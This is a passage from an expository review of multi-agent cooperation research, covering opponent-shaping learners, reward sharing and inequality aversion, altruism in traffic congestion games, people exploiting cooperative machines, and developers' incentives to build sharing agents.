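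Willis and colleagues object that contracts over actions are burdensome to write, because such contracts may need terms for every combination of actions in every state. The fixed-share contract that Willis and colleagues propose covers only earnings. The experiments partly address this objection, since each contract in Cleanup and Harvest was specified by a single number. But the researchers who ran them chose what that number would govern, already knowing that cleaning and restraint were what mattered. They acknowledge that writing contracts by hand does not scale well and propose that agents learn which features of a situation to contract on.

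### Anticipating how a partner will adapt

Agents that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other through their ordinary actions, without payments or contracts. Suppose that two agents in the two-choice game cooperate until one defects, after which both defect forever. Defecting gains an agent 1 immediately but costs it 4 in every later meeting. If *δ* is the chance of another meeting after each one, cooperating is at least as good when

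$$\frac{4}{1-\delta} \geq 5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta \geq \frac{1}{5}$$

A fairly small chance of meeting again is therefore enough. But repeated games have many other equilibria, and ordinary selfish learners often settle on mutual defection. Each learner treats its partner's current behaviour as fixed and doesn't account for how its own actions affect what the partner learns.

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes this effect into account. A LOLA agent calculates how its behaviour will change its partner's next learning step, then adjusts its behaviour to make that change favourable to itself. To do this, it needs the partner's parameters, rewards and learning rule, which a rival developer has little reason to reveal. Later methods require less:

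| Method | What the agent uses to influence its partner |
|---|---|
| LOLA (2018) | The partner's parameters, rewards and learning rule |
| Advantage Alignment (2025) | Estimates of how good an action is for the partner |
| In-context inference (2026) | The history of play |
| DUOS (2026) | Both agents' actions and its own rewards |

Advantage Alignment, a method by Duque and colleagues, works with more than two agents and with agents that see only part of their environment. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its central formula:

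$$A_{i,t}^{*} = A_{i,t} + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_{i,k}\right) A_{j,t}$$

*A*ᵢ,ₜ measures how much better the actions at step *t* were for agent *i* than it expected. The inner sum adds up the agent's recent values of *A*, with older ones counting for less because γ is below 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. This produces a form of reciprocity, in which the agent favours actions that help the others if things have gone better than it expected and actions that hurt them if things have gone worse.

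Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained agents on long histories that contain evidence of how their partners learn, and explained why this can lead selfish agents to cooperate. A partner can extort an agent that adapts quickly by defecting often but cooperating just enough to make the agent's own cooperation worthwhile. When two agents both adapt and attempt extortion, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and they can end up cooperating fully.

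Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues produced the same process with ordinary reinforcement learning in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). Each agent played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies. To do well against the programs, an agent had to work out its partner's strategy during the game and adjust to it. That ability made it open to extortion by other learners, and across ten runs the learners came to cooperate with one another. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting.

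In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a computer search to find a learning rule, DUOS, that uses no private information about its partner once training is over. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, tested over 50 matches of 20 rounds, two agents using DUOS both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end. When DUOS played a plain learner, the plain learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds by the end and DUOS in 16.4%. When the researchers replayed these matches with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the start, the plain learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. DUOS had therefore drawn out the plain learner's cooperation by changing its own behaviour over time, not through its final strategy alone.

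These methods therefore produce cooperation mainly between agents that are about equally good at influencing each other. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found a similar problem in language models. Agents trained to influence their partners reduced their own cooperation sooner when those partners started out more cooperative. If a developer releases a simple, trusting learner, it might cooperate with everyone and get little in return.

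Agents can also reciprocate in long encounters without being told who their partner is. Weis and colleagues' agents inferred whom they were facing from how their partner played. When the researchers told them the partner's identity or strategy at the start, cooperation collapsed, because the agents no longer had to learn about their partner during the game. Learning during play doesn't help agents that meet for a single deal, or victims of a partner that can return under a new name.

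The evidence also comes mostly from very simple games. When Lee and colleagues tried their method in a coin-collecting game, the rule it produced was almost the same as ordinary reinforcement learning and did not influence the partner. They leave the games Cleanup and Harvest to future work.

### Judging others from one's own experience

Agents can also take account of one another without payments, contracts or reported rewards. Mohamed and colleagues showed this with agents that estimate one another's rewards from their own experience. Such agents are not purely self-interested, because a developer still has to train its agent to care about the estimates.

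In the five-agent version of Escape Room, three agents had to pull the lever, so the best possible total reward was 17. Over eight runs, plain learners averaged −0.3, while inequality-averse agents reached 17.0 whether they used estimated rewards or saw the true ones. But the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode and lost 1 each time. Under Yang and colleagues' method, the agents that left through the door would have given them reward. Mohamed and colleagues added a running record of past gains to make the agents share the loss. The agents did share it, but their total fell to about a quarter of the optimum.

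In Cleanup, the most productive group saw the true rewards and collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent got none. Agents that used estimates instead and disliked inequality collected about 12% fewer, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and received about a fifth of the apples. When each agent could see only the area around it instead of the whole map, inequality-averse agents misjudged one another's prospects and cooperation collapsed. Agents that valued the others' gains, and used the estimates to adjust how they learned from each action, kept cooperating.

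Mohamed and colleagues also tested what happens when the estimates are wrong. They had two of the five Cleanup agents value an apple at 2 instead of 1, and the others could not detect this. Agents that used estimates still divided their earnings more evenly than agents that saw the true rewards, and the two groups' total earnings were similar. But neither group gave more apples to the agents that valued them most.

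## What happens when only some agents share

In most experiments so far, every agent in a group had the same attitude to the others' rewards, as with Radke and colleagues' uniform credos. A developer can set that attitude only in its own agents, so a realistic population would contain some agents that share and others that don't. Such a group often does better than a selfish one and worse than one that shares fully, but researchers who study road traffic have found cases in which adding some altruists leaves the group worse off than if everyone had been selfish.

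### Selfish and altruistic drivers

The usual model of traffic has a very large number of drivers travelling between the same two places. The delay on a road, ℓ(*x*), depends on the share *x* of the traffic that uses it. A selfish driver takes the road with the shortest delay. An altruistic driver also counts the extra delay it causes to everyone else on the road, so its cost is

$$\ell(x) + x\,\ell'(x)$$

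where ℓ′(*x*) is the rate at which the delay rises as traffic increases. The sum is the driver's effect on the total delay, so the altruist is trained, in effect, on a difference reward.

Suppose one road always takes an hour and a second takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers who use it. Selfish drivers all take the second road because it is never slower, so every journey takes an hour. If half of them took the first road instead, the average journey would fall to 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the average journey time in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible average, which here is 60/45, or 4/3. In this model, no network with linear delays has a higher price of anarchy.

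Altruistic drivers avoid the problem because they treat the second road's travel time as 2*x*, so they leave it once it carries more than half the traffic. If a quarter of the drivers are altruists, they take the first road, and the average journey falls to just under 49 minutes. If half are altruists, it falls to the optimum of 45. The altruists still travel for an hour, though, while the selfish drivers now take 30 minutes.

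### A mixture that does worse than selfishness

*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) proved that altruists can also make traffic worse. The proof uses three roads. Road 1 always takes 2 hours, road 2 takes 2*x* hours, and road 3 always takes 1 hour. Half of the drivers (group A) can use only roads 1 and 2, and the other half (group B) can use all three.

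If everyone is selfish, group A takes road 2 and group B takes road 3. Each journey lasts an hour, which is also the best possible average. Suppose group A becomes altruistic while group B is using road 2. Road 2 takes an hour, so group B has no reason to move to road 3. A driver from group A who joined road 2 would travel for an hour and add another hour to the other drivers' total delay. An altruistic driver counts both hours, which makes road 2 no better than road 1, and so stays on road 1.

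| Group A | Group B | A's journey | B's journey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Altruistic | Selfish | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| Altruistic | Altruistic | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |

The altruists in group A leave road 2 to group B, even though road 3 is just as fast for group B. If group B were altruistic too, it would take road 3 and leave road 2 to group A.

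With these exact delays, the outcome in the first row is also an equilibrium when only group A is altruistic, so the drivers might be lucky and end up there. But the harm doesn't depend on a tie. If road 3 takes 1.1 hours instead, the half-altruistic population has only one equilibrium, which averages 1.5 hours, while a selfish population averages 1.1 hours.

Brown worked out how bad such mixtures can get in series-parallel networks, which are built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. If a share *s* of the traffic is selfish and delays are polynomials of degree *p*, the total delay is at most

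$$1 + p \cdot \min(s,\, 1-s)$$

times what it would be if everyone were selfish. For linear delays, *p* is 1, so the harm is greatest at an even split, where the total can be 1.5 times the all-selfish one. This is more than the 4/3 that selfishness itself can cost. If delays grow with the fourth power of traffic, an even split can triple the total delay, while the price of anarchy for selfish drivers is about 2.15.

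These are worst cases, and most networks will do better. The formula is also fairly reassuring for the first developer to try altruism. If its cars make up 5% of the traffic and delays are linear, they can raise the total delay by at most 5%. But any harm falls on the passengers of the altruistic cars, because in these networks the selfish drivers' combined delay is never higher than it would be if everyone were selfish.

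A developer could avoid the harm in the three-road example without getting anyone else to share reward. A dispatcher in charge of group A could send the whole group down road 2, and group B would then do best to use road 3. The altruists miss this solution because each one treats the other drivers' choices as fixed, much as ordinary learners do in repeated games.

Payments can fail in the same way. A city can make selfish drivers behave like altruists by charging each driver a toll equal to the delay they cause others. Brown points out that his results on partial altruism also apply to tolls when some drivers ignore them.

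### When altruists always help

The three-road example depends on group A being unable to use road 3. If the road were open to everyone, the altruists would take it instead of road 1, and every journey would last an hour. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proved that replacing selfish drivers with altruists never raises the total delay if three conditions hold:

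1. The network is series-parallel.
2. Every driver can use every permitted route.
3. Drivers may combine road segments freely, so every route that exists on the map is permitted.

Hill and Brown give examples in which altruists do harm when either of the last two conditions fails. One is a version of the three-road network. In the other, all drivers have the same routes, but anyone who starts on a particular segment can't continue onto one of the segments that follow it. When half of the drivers become altruistic, they move to a slower road to keep another route clear, but the selfish drivers crowd onto that route and the total delay rises from 4 to 5.

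Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, found a similar benefit from altruists in a model with a limited number of drivers. Each driver picks one road from the same set, and delays are linear. If a share *a* of the drivers are complete altruists and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most

$$\frac{4-2a}{3-a}$$

This falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 when half are altruists, and to 1 when all are.

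A developer deciding whether its agents should share reward needs to know whether the other agents have the same options, and often they won't. A delivery robot can't use a motorway, and a purchasing agent may have access to only some of the suppliers that its competitors use. An agent that shares reward may then make sacrifices for agents that could easily have chosen another option.

Altruism can also keep a group stuck in a bad equilibrium. Chen and colleagues show this with players who split the cost of a facility. Suppose ten players share a facility that costs 20, so each pays 2, although another facility would cost only 1 in total. A selfish player would switch and pay 1 alone. But the other nine would still have to cover the 20, so the switch would raise the group's total cost to 21. A player that gives equal weight to its own cost and the group's compares (2 + 20)/2 with (1 + 21)/2.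 Both are 11, so it has no reason to switch. Selfish players would all stay only if the first facility cost 10 or less, because each would then pay at most 1.

Altruism can also make the worst equilibrium worse in general linear congestion games, where players may need several roads and have different routes available. If every player gives weight α to the group's total cost and 1 − α to its own, the price of anarchy is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), which rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for complete altruists. The guarantee on the best equilibrium improves, however. Chen and colleagues prove that its cost is at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum, so complete altruists always have an optimal equilibrium. They may fail to reach it, and a common reward has the same weakness.

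Caring about only some of the others can be worse still. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) lets each player care about every other player to a different degree, but never more than about itself. The price of anarchy is then 17/3, or about 5.7. It is still 17/3 when each pair of players either care about each other fully or not at all. Agents that share reward only with their developer's other agents would fit that description, although Bilò's result doesn't imply that they would usually do so badly.

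Players can also care too much about others. Bilò describes earlier work by Caragiannis and colleagues on players who each choose one road from the same set, giving weight γ to the others' delays and 1 − γ to their own. The price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 1 as γ rises from 0 to 0.5. It then rises again, passing 4/3 at γ = 0.7 and growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A player who ignores their own delay has no reason to leave a very slow road if nobody else is on it.

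### Varied populations in Cleanup and Harvest

The traffic results describe equilibria, not how agents learn. McKee and colleagues trained learning agents whose concern for others varied within a population. They based this concern on social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how someone prefers to divide gains between self and others, given as an angle. If agent *i* earns *r*ᵢ and the others in its group earn r̄₋ᵢ on average, the group's reward angle from its point of view is

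$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

The angle is 0° if the agent earns everything, 45° if it earns the same as the others' average and 90° if it earns nothing while they earn something. Each agent has a target angle, θ*, and trains on

$$U_i = r_i - w\,|\theta^{*} - \theta|$$

where *w* sets how much it minds missing the target. An agent with a target of 75° wants the others to earn almost four times as much as it does.

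The angle differs from a credo because it measures only how reward is divided. Apart from its interest in its own earnings, an agent with a 45° target is as satisfied when everyone earns 1 as when everyone earns 100. A 45° population therefore doesn't have a common reward. A 90° agent wants to earn nothing relative to the others, which resembles the excessive concern in Caragiannis and colleagues' model.

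McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play each episode. In 12 uniform populations per game, all agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In another 80 per game, targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°, with a standard deviation of 5.6° to 11.3°. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. The table shows the average group total and equality score:

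| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

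In Cleanup, the varied population with an average of 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists and divided its earnings much more evenly. In HarvestPatch, it earned a quarter less than the uniform altruists but again divided its earnings far more evenly.

McKee and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents divide the work. In a uniform population, altruists all want the others to collect the apples, but they still specialise and keep their roles when the group changes. If 6 of the 30 agents collected apples, for example, about three in ten randomly drawn groups of five would have no collector. In a varied population, agents lean towards different roles from the start and meet many kinds of partner, so they are more likely to learn both to support the group and to collect.

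The behaviour of individual agents fits this account. In one varied population from HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left a patch's last apple alone and kept further away from other agents, which spread the picking across patches. In one from Cleanup, they cleaned more of the river and went to clean while there were still apples in view. The more a Cleanup agent's target favoured the others, the less it earned compared with them, and each extra degree in its target went with about two extra degrees in the angle it experienced.

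The evidence that variety itself helped is weaker than the totals suggest. McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the varied population with that average could have succeeded in Cleanup because of the average rather than the variation. Uniform and varied populations can be compared directly only at 45°, where the varied one earned 15% more in HarvestPatch and both earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Among the varied populations, a wider spread went with slightly higher median earnings in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup. However, the researchers had chosen *w* to suit uniform altruists, so unfavourable tuning does not explain the uniform altruists' poor result in Cleanup.

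With an average target of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, about two thirds of the agents in a varied population have targets between 67.5° and 82.5°, so nearly all of them strongly favour the others. Such a population is not a mixture of sharers and non-sharers. Populations with averages of 45° or less earned next to nothing in Cleanup, and at 60° the results varied enormously from one population to another. The experiment therefore suggests that altruists do better if they are not all alike, but it doesn't show how many selfish agents they could support.

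### People and cooperative machines

Mixed populations will often include people, whose attitudes a developer can't set. A cooperative agent would be fairly safe among people if they returned a machine's cooperation as readily as a person's. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this in nine experiments with nearly 2,000 participants, most of whom played a single game for small amounts of money. They told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI system. In most of the games, the system cooperated about as often as people did.

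In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. 75% of second players chose the equal split when the first player was a person who had trusted them, but only 34% did when it was an AI system.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI system |
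|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% |

People cooperated less with machines than with other people when they could gain by it. Distrust does not explain the difference. In the Trust game, 83% of second players had expected the AI system to cooperate and 79% had expected a person to, and first players trusted both about equally. Nor did people mainly want to beat the machines. In the Stag Hunt, a player can finish ahead of a cooperative partner only by accepting less than cooperation would bring, and there the difference in cooperation was not statistically significant.

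The Reciprocity game tests this most directly. The second player gains nothing by continuing the game rather than ending it, so continuing is a kindness. The first player then either splits four prizes equally or takes them all. Most people took all four when their partner was a machine that had continued the game, and they reported much less guilt than people who took all four from a human.

The effect is strongest in the Trust game, where it is far too large to be chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, where players choose at the same time, Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. With two-sided tests, both p-values would be just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers also repeated two of the games with new descriptions of the AI system. People still exploited it in the Trust game, even when its winnings went to an institution,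 but the effect was weaker in Chicken.

However, exploitation of machines is not universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and compared their results with those of the earlier American participants. Among second players in the Trust game, 66% of the Japanese cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI system, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the figures were 41% and 42%. Japanese participants who exploited a machine rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

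The Japanese experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, so people in Japan may still exploit machines a little. There is better evidence that they do so less than Americans, but it comes mainly from the Trust game. The researchers also mention a British experiment that found exploitation similar to that in the United States. A developer can't assume that people cooperate equally everywhere, and a policy that works in Japan might work badly in the United States.

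Cooperative machines may also replace people's efforts instead of adding to them. *The art of compensation* describes an earlier experiment with groups of six that had to avoid a collective loss. When three members were AI agents that had succeeded at this before, the mixed groups avoided the loss no more often than all-human groups, but the people in them earned more on average. The same paper cites a review of more than 90 experiments, which found that people generally act more selfishly towards computerised players.

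Current language models may be particularly easy to exploit. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared openly available models with people over 100 rounds. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time. Suppose a model that cooperates 80% of the time played such people in the two-choice game, where a player who cooperates gives up 1 and the other player gains 5. If neither side adjusted, the model would earn about 0.6 per round and the person about 3.7. But those rates come from separate groups of models and people, and either might behave differently when playing the other.

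Most of the experiments by Karpus and colleagues allowed only one encounter and no conversation, which removes two of the main ways people come to cooperate. They cite earlier work in which algorithms got people to cooperate over repeated games when people thought they might be playing a person, but cooperation collapsed when people knew their partner was a machine. In another experiment they cite, people cooperated more efficiently with a robot that talked openly as a robot than with each other. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) calls communication between people and AI "almost entirely untested" in strategic settings and studies it in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a language model.

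People may also exploit an agent less if they know that someone stands to lose. In the main games, no person lost anything when the machine was exploited, because its points benefited nobody. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its earnings determined what another person received. Agents in real negotiations always act for some principal, so a developer could make that principal more visible instead of making the agent less cooperative. But people still exploited the machine in the Trust game when it earned money for an institution, so naming a company as the principal may not be enough.

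## Whether a developer would build an agent that shares

A developer may decide not to build an agent that shares if selfish agents and people will exploit it. In the two-choice game, an agent that puts less than 5/6 of its weight on its own reward cooperates whatever its partner does, while a selfish agent always defects. Suppose two developers each choose which kind to build, and each cares about what its agent's principal earns. The principals earn 4 each if both developers build sharing agents, and nothing if both build selfish ones. If only one developer builds a sharing agent, that agent's principal loses 1 and the other principal gains 5.

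These are the payoffs of the original game, with developers in place of agents. A selfish agent earns 1 more whatever the rival builds, so reward weighting only moves the dilemma from the agents to the developers. The experiments on reward weighting could not reveal this problem because in each one, a single research group set every agent's reward.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies situations in which several principals each send an agent to act for them. It proves that the principals can fall arbitrarily far short of their best joint result even if every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and pursues them without error. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a coast road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway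 or 2 on the coast road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3, although they would average 4 if they took different roads. The paper leaves out how principals respond to one another's choice of agent, which economists have studied since the 1980s.

### Agreements between two developers and between many

An agreement can solve the developers' dilemma if it binds only when both of them sign. Signing is then never worse than refusing. A developer that signs alone loses nothing, because its agent stays selfish, and if both sign, each principal earns 4 instead of 0.

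This works because a developer that refuses can expect no more than 0. Willis and colleagues point out that it might expect more in the game of Chicken. In that game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A player who is confident that its opponent will give way can get 4 without a contract but only 3 with one, so it has no reason to sign.

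Each developer also needs to know that the others are keeping the agreement. Payments leave a record, but a developer can't easily check whether a rival has trained its agent as promised. Willis and colleagues mention a proposal in which each party submits a program that can inspect or simulate the other programs before it acts. This is easy to imagine for short programs, but inspecting a large neural network's parameters reveals much less about how it will behave, and a developer may not want a competitor to run copies of its agent.

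Agreements are harder with many developers, because one that stays out can still benefit from the others' cooperation. Suppose ten agents play a public goods game in which each can put 1 into a pot, the pot triples, and all ten split it equally. Agents whose developers sign an agreement share their rewards equally with one another. A signer's contribution of 1 returns 0.3 to each player, so it benefits the signers as a group only if there are at least four of them, and if there are fewer, nobody contributes.

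| Developers that sign | Each signer gains | Each outsider gains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – |

If all ten developers have signed, one can raise its gain from 2.0 to 2.7 by leaving. Others have the same incentive to leave until only four remain. None of those four wants to leave, because the other three would then stop contributing and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.2 to 0. With four signers, the ten developers gain a total of 8, compared with 20 if all of them signed.

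Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts avoid this by requiring every agent to accept, so a developer that refuses loses its whole gain of 2.0. But if one developer refused, the other nine could still gain 1.7 each by signing a new agreement without it, so it may doubt that refusing would end the sharing. The rule also gives every developer a veto, which it can use to demand better terms. A marketplace that admits only agents whose developers have signed would be more robust, provided that a developer loses more by being excluded than the 0.7 it gains by leaving.

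### Why a weight on a rival's profit can pay

A selfish agent in the two-choice game defects whatever agent it meets, so a developer can't change its behavior by building a different agent to face it. But in many markets, competitors do respond to such a change. Economists study this problem as strategic delegation, asking whether an owner who cares only about profit should pay a manager to pursue something else. The owner corresponds to a developer acting for its principal, and the manager to the agent. John Vickers published an early analysis in 1985.

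Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, let each owner choose how much weight, θ, her manager puts on the rival firm's profit. In their simplest example, two firms have no costs and sell similar products. Firm *i* sells

$$q_i = 1 - p_i + z\,p_j$$

where *p*ᵢ is its own price, *p*ⱼ is the rival's price and *z* describes how strongly customers respond to the rival's price. A manager who maximises his own firm's profit plus θ times the rival's will charge

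$$p_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + z(1+\theta_i)\,p_j\bigr)$$

A higher θ raises his price, because he minds taking customers from the other firm. He also charges more when the rival does.

When *z* = 0.5 and both managers are selfish, each firm charges 0.67 and earns 0.444. If one owner instead sets θ to 0.26 and the rival's manager knows it, her firm raises its price to 0.71. The rival, expecting this, raises its own to 0.68. The first firm's profit rises slightly, to 0.446, and the rival's rises more, to 0.460. The first owner still gains by giving her manager some concern for a competitor that remains selfish.

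The same weight lowers the first firm's profit if the firms compete on quantity, where each decides how much to produce and prices adjust until everything sells. A manager who cares about the rival produces less. The rival responds by producing more, and the first firm's profit falls from 0.480 to 0.474 while the rival's rises to 0.497. The owner therefore wants an aggressive manager, who will make the rival cut back by producing more.

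The table shows what happens when both owners choose their best weights, and what would happen under a common reward:

| Firms compete on | Weight on rival's profit | Price | Sales per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0 (selfish) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.444 |
| Price | 0.33 (owners' choice) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.469 |
| Quantity | 0 (selfish) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.480 |
| Quantity | −0.20 (owners' choice) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.469 |
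| Either | 1 (common reward) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

When firms compete on price, owners voluntarily move their managers' incentives part of the way towards a common reward. When firms compete on quantity, owners move those incentives in the opposite direction, and both end up poorer than if neither had changed them. This second dilemma between owners pushes them towards agents that are rewarded for harming each other.

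The same pattern appears when managers have no direct stake in a rival's profit. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987), owners reward managers for a mixture of profit and sales. Under quantity competition, owners encourage sales, and if there are two firms with equal costs, each earns 28% less than it would if managers simply maximised profit. Under price competition, owners discourage sales, and prices and profits rise. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) reached the same conclusion. Fershtman and Judd also proved that under quantity competition the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows, because each firm has less influence on the others. A developer with hundreds of small competitors therefore has little to gain from this kind of commitment.

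All of these results assume that the rival knows how the owner has set the manager's incentives. If the rival in the pricing example wrongly believes it faces a selfish manager, it keeps charging 0.67. The firm with θ = 0.26 still charges more than it otherwise would, and its profit falls from 0.444 to 0.443. A weight that nobody can see only lowers the firm's profit. Fershtman and Judd reply that competitors would eventually learn one another's incentives through repeated play, and that every owner wants hers to be known. But an owner also has a reason to announce a weight of 0.26 and secretly set it to zero, so a rival has little reason to believe her announcement unless it can check the weight.

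### Which agents would spread

Developers might not calculate any of this. They might just copy whichever agents earn the most, and an agent's concern for others would then spread or die out much as a biological trait does. Economists have modelled this process for people. In their models, individuals act on preferences that may include concern for others, but the types that earn the most for themselves become more common.

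*Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (Bester and Güth, 1994) found that the answer depends on how people respond to one another. In the model, as set out in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018), a player who chooses *x* against an opponent's *y* earns *x*(*b* − *x* + *cy*), and each player can see the other's preferences. The stable type puts a weight of 1 − *c*/2 on its own earnings and *c*/2 on the other's. It is altruistic if *c* is positive, meaning that each player does more when the other does more, and spiteful if *c* is negative. Bester and Güth missed the spiteful case because they considered only players with no ill will, and two later papers corrected this.

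With *b* = 1, the earnings formula is the same as the profit formula in Miller and Pazgal's price competition. At *c* = 0.5, the stable type puts three quarters of its weight on itself and a quarter on its opponent, the same 3 to 1 ratio that the owners chose. Imitation and calculation therefore lead to the same agent. Altruists succeed here because selfish opponents treat them better, not because they help one another, since a rare altruist in a large population almost never meets another.

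Visible preferences can also help bullies. Alger and Weibull describe a contest in which two aggressive players lose 1 each and two peaceful players get 2 each. When an aggressive player meets a peaceful one, the aggressive player gets 4 and the peaceful one gets nothing. Two selfish players are each aggressive two thirds of the time and earn 0.67 on average. But a selfish player that can see its opponent will always be aggressive does best to give way. Players that are always aggressive therefore multiply until they make up 10/13 of the population, when both types earn only 0.15 on average. A developer that can prove how it trained its agent can use that proof to make threats as well as promises.

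Selfish types usually outcompete altruists when preferences are hidden, because nobody can recognise an altruist and treat it better. *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) proves that purely self-interested types are then stable in almost any standard setting, as long as the population divides into many groups.

That result also relies on rare types seldom meeting each other, which may not hold for AI agents because one developer can supply many of them. Suppose a share *m* of each agent's encounters are with agents from the same developer, and agents can't tell who built their partner. If the developer switches all its agents from selfish to sharing in the two-choice game, each loses 1 in every encounter and gains 5 in a share *m* of them. The switch leaves them better off if 5*m* is greater than 1, so a developer that supplies more than a fifth of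 its agents' partners should build sharing agents whatever its rivals do. Biologists use the same condition, called Hamilton's rule, to explain altruism between relatives.

If agents can recognise their own kind, the developer can do better still by having them cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. Alger and Weibull show that such a type can invade a selfish population in a prisoner's dilemma, because it does as well as the selfish players against outsiders and better among its own. It may succeed even when preferences are hidden, if agents choose whom to deal with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) proves that a "parochial efficient" type, which gets the best available result with its own kind, outcompetes other types in any game. These models give developers more reason to build agents that share within one company's products than with everybody.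 This is worrying because, in Bilò's traffic results, caring about only some of the others could make the worst equilibrium much worse.

### What users want from an agent

A developer also has to find customers. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked people about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. Participants approved of such cars and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred cars that protected passengers for themselves. They also disapproved of laws requiring self-sacrificing cars, and said they would be less willing to buy a self-driving car under such a law. The questions concerned rare, fatal accidents, so the answers may exaggerate how much people would object to an agent that sometimes gives up a few pounds. But the structure is the same as in the two-choice game, where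 each principal does best if everyone else's agent shares.

Some researchers already treat a lack of toughness in negotiation as a defect to fix. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes an agent as a delegate entrusted with a principal's preferences, and argues that the usual training of general-purpose assistants doesn't suit this role. The researchers trained a small, four-billion-parameter model to reason about what the other party wants and use that reasoning on its principal's behalf. A company that buys an agent to negotiate with suppliers would probably pay for this skill, but it would need a good reason to pay for an agent that also valued the suppliers' profits.

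Developers haven't converged on one attitude to cooperation, however. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models in 38 games and found that those from different providers differ in how much they cooperate. How much an agent cooperates affects what its principal earns, so customers could eventually choose between providers on this basis, much as assumed in the evolutionary models.

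People sometimes want their delegates to cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants chose a program to play for them in games where a group must contribute to a common goal. Groups cooperated more when they delegated, apparently because participants had committed themselves in advance and could not react in anger to what others did. They did so both in games where everyone stands to lose if the group fails and in public goods games, where a selfish participant would contribute nothing. However, the review also cites work in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating.

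A developer could let each principal set how much its agent values others. That would respect the principals' wishes, but they would then face the same dilemma themselves, since each would earn 1 more by choosing the selfish setting. An agent with a hidden weight on the other side's reward gives away its principal's money without asking. Reward transfer fits better with loyalty to the principal, because once two principals have agreed to exchange enough of their earnings, each agent serves its own principal best by cooperating.

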